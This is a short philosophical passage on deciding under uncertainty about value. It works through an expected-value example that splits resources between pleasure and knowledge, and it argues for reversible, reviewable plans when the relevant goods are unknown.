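Changing how we choose makes more sense when we don't know what our measure should include. If a doctor knows that her unconscious patient cares about walking as well as living longer, she should weigh both. If she has no idea what he cares about, she has a reason to prefer a treatment she can reverse, and to wait for him to wake up if she can. She can do this without thinking that he deserves only a good enough recovery.

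Even then, she may be maximising something. Suppose the planner with 100 units thinks two theories are equally likely, one on which only pleasure matters and one on which value is √(*xy*), where *x* is pleasure and *y* is knowledge. Suppose too that she can compare the theories on a common scale, which many philosophers doubt. Spending everything on pleasure and splitting the units evenly both have an expected value of 50. The maximum is about 60, with about 85 units of pleasure and 15 of knowledge. She can therefore keep some knowledge and still be maximising expected value, given her uncertainty about which theory is true.

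This works for doubts the planner can describe. She can give some probability to the theory that knowledge matters because she has thought of knowledge. For goods nobody has thought of, she has no formula to put into the calculation and has to rely on cruder precautions, such as choosing reversible plans, reviewing the results and distrusting options that ordinary people would never consider.
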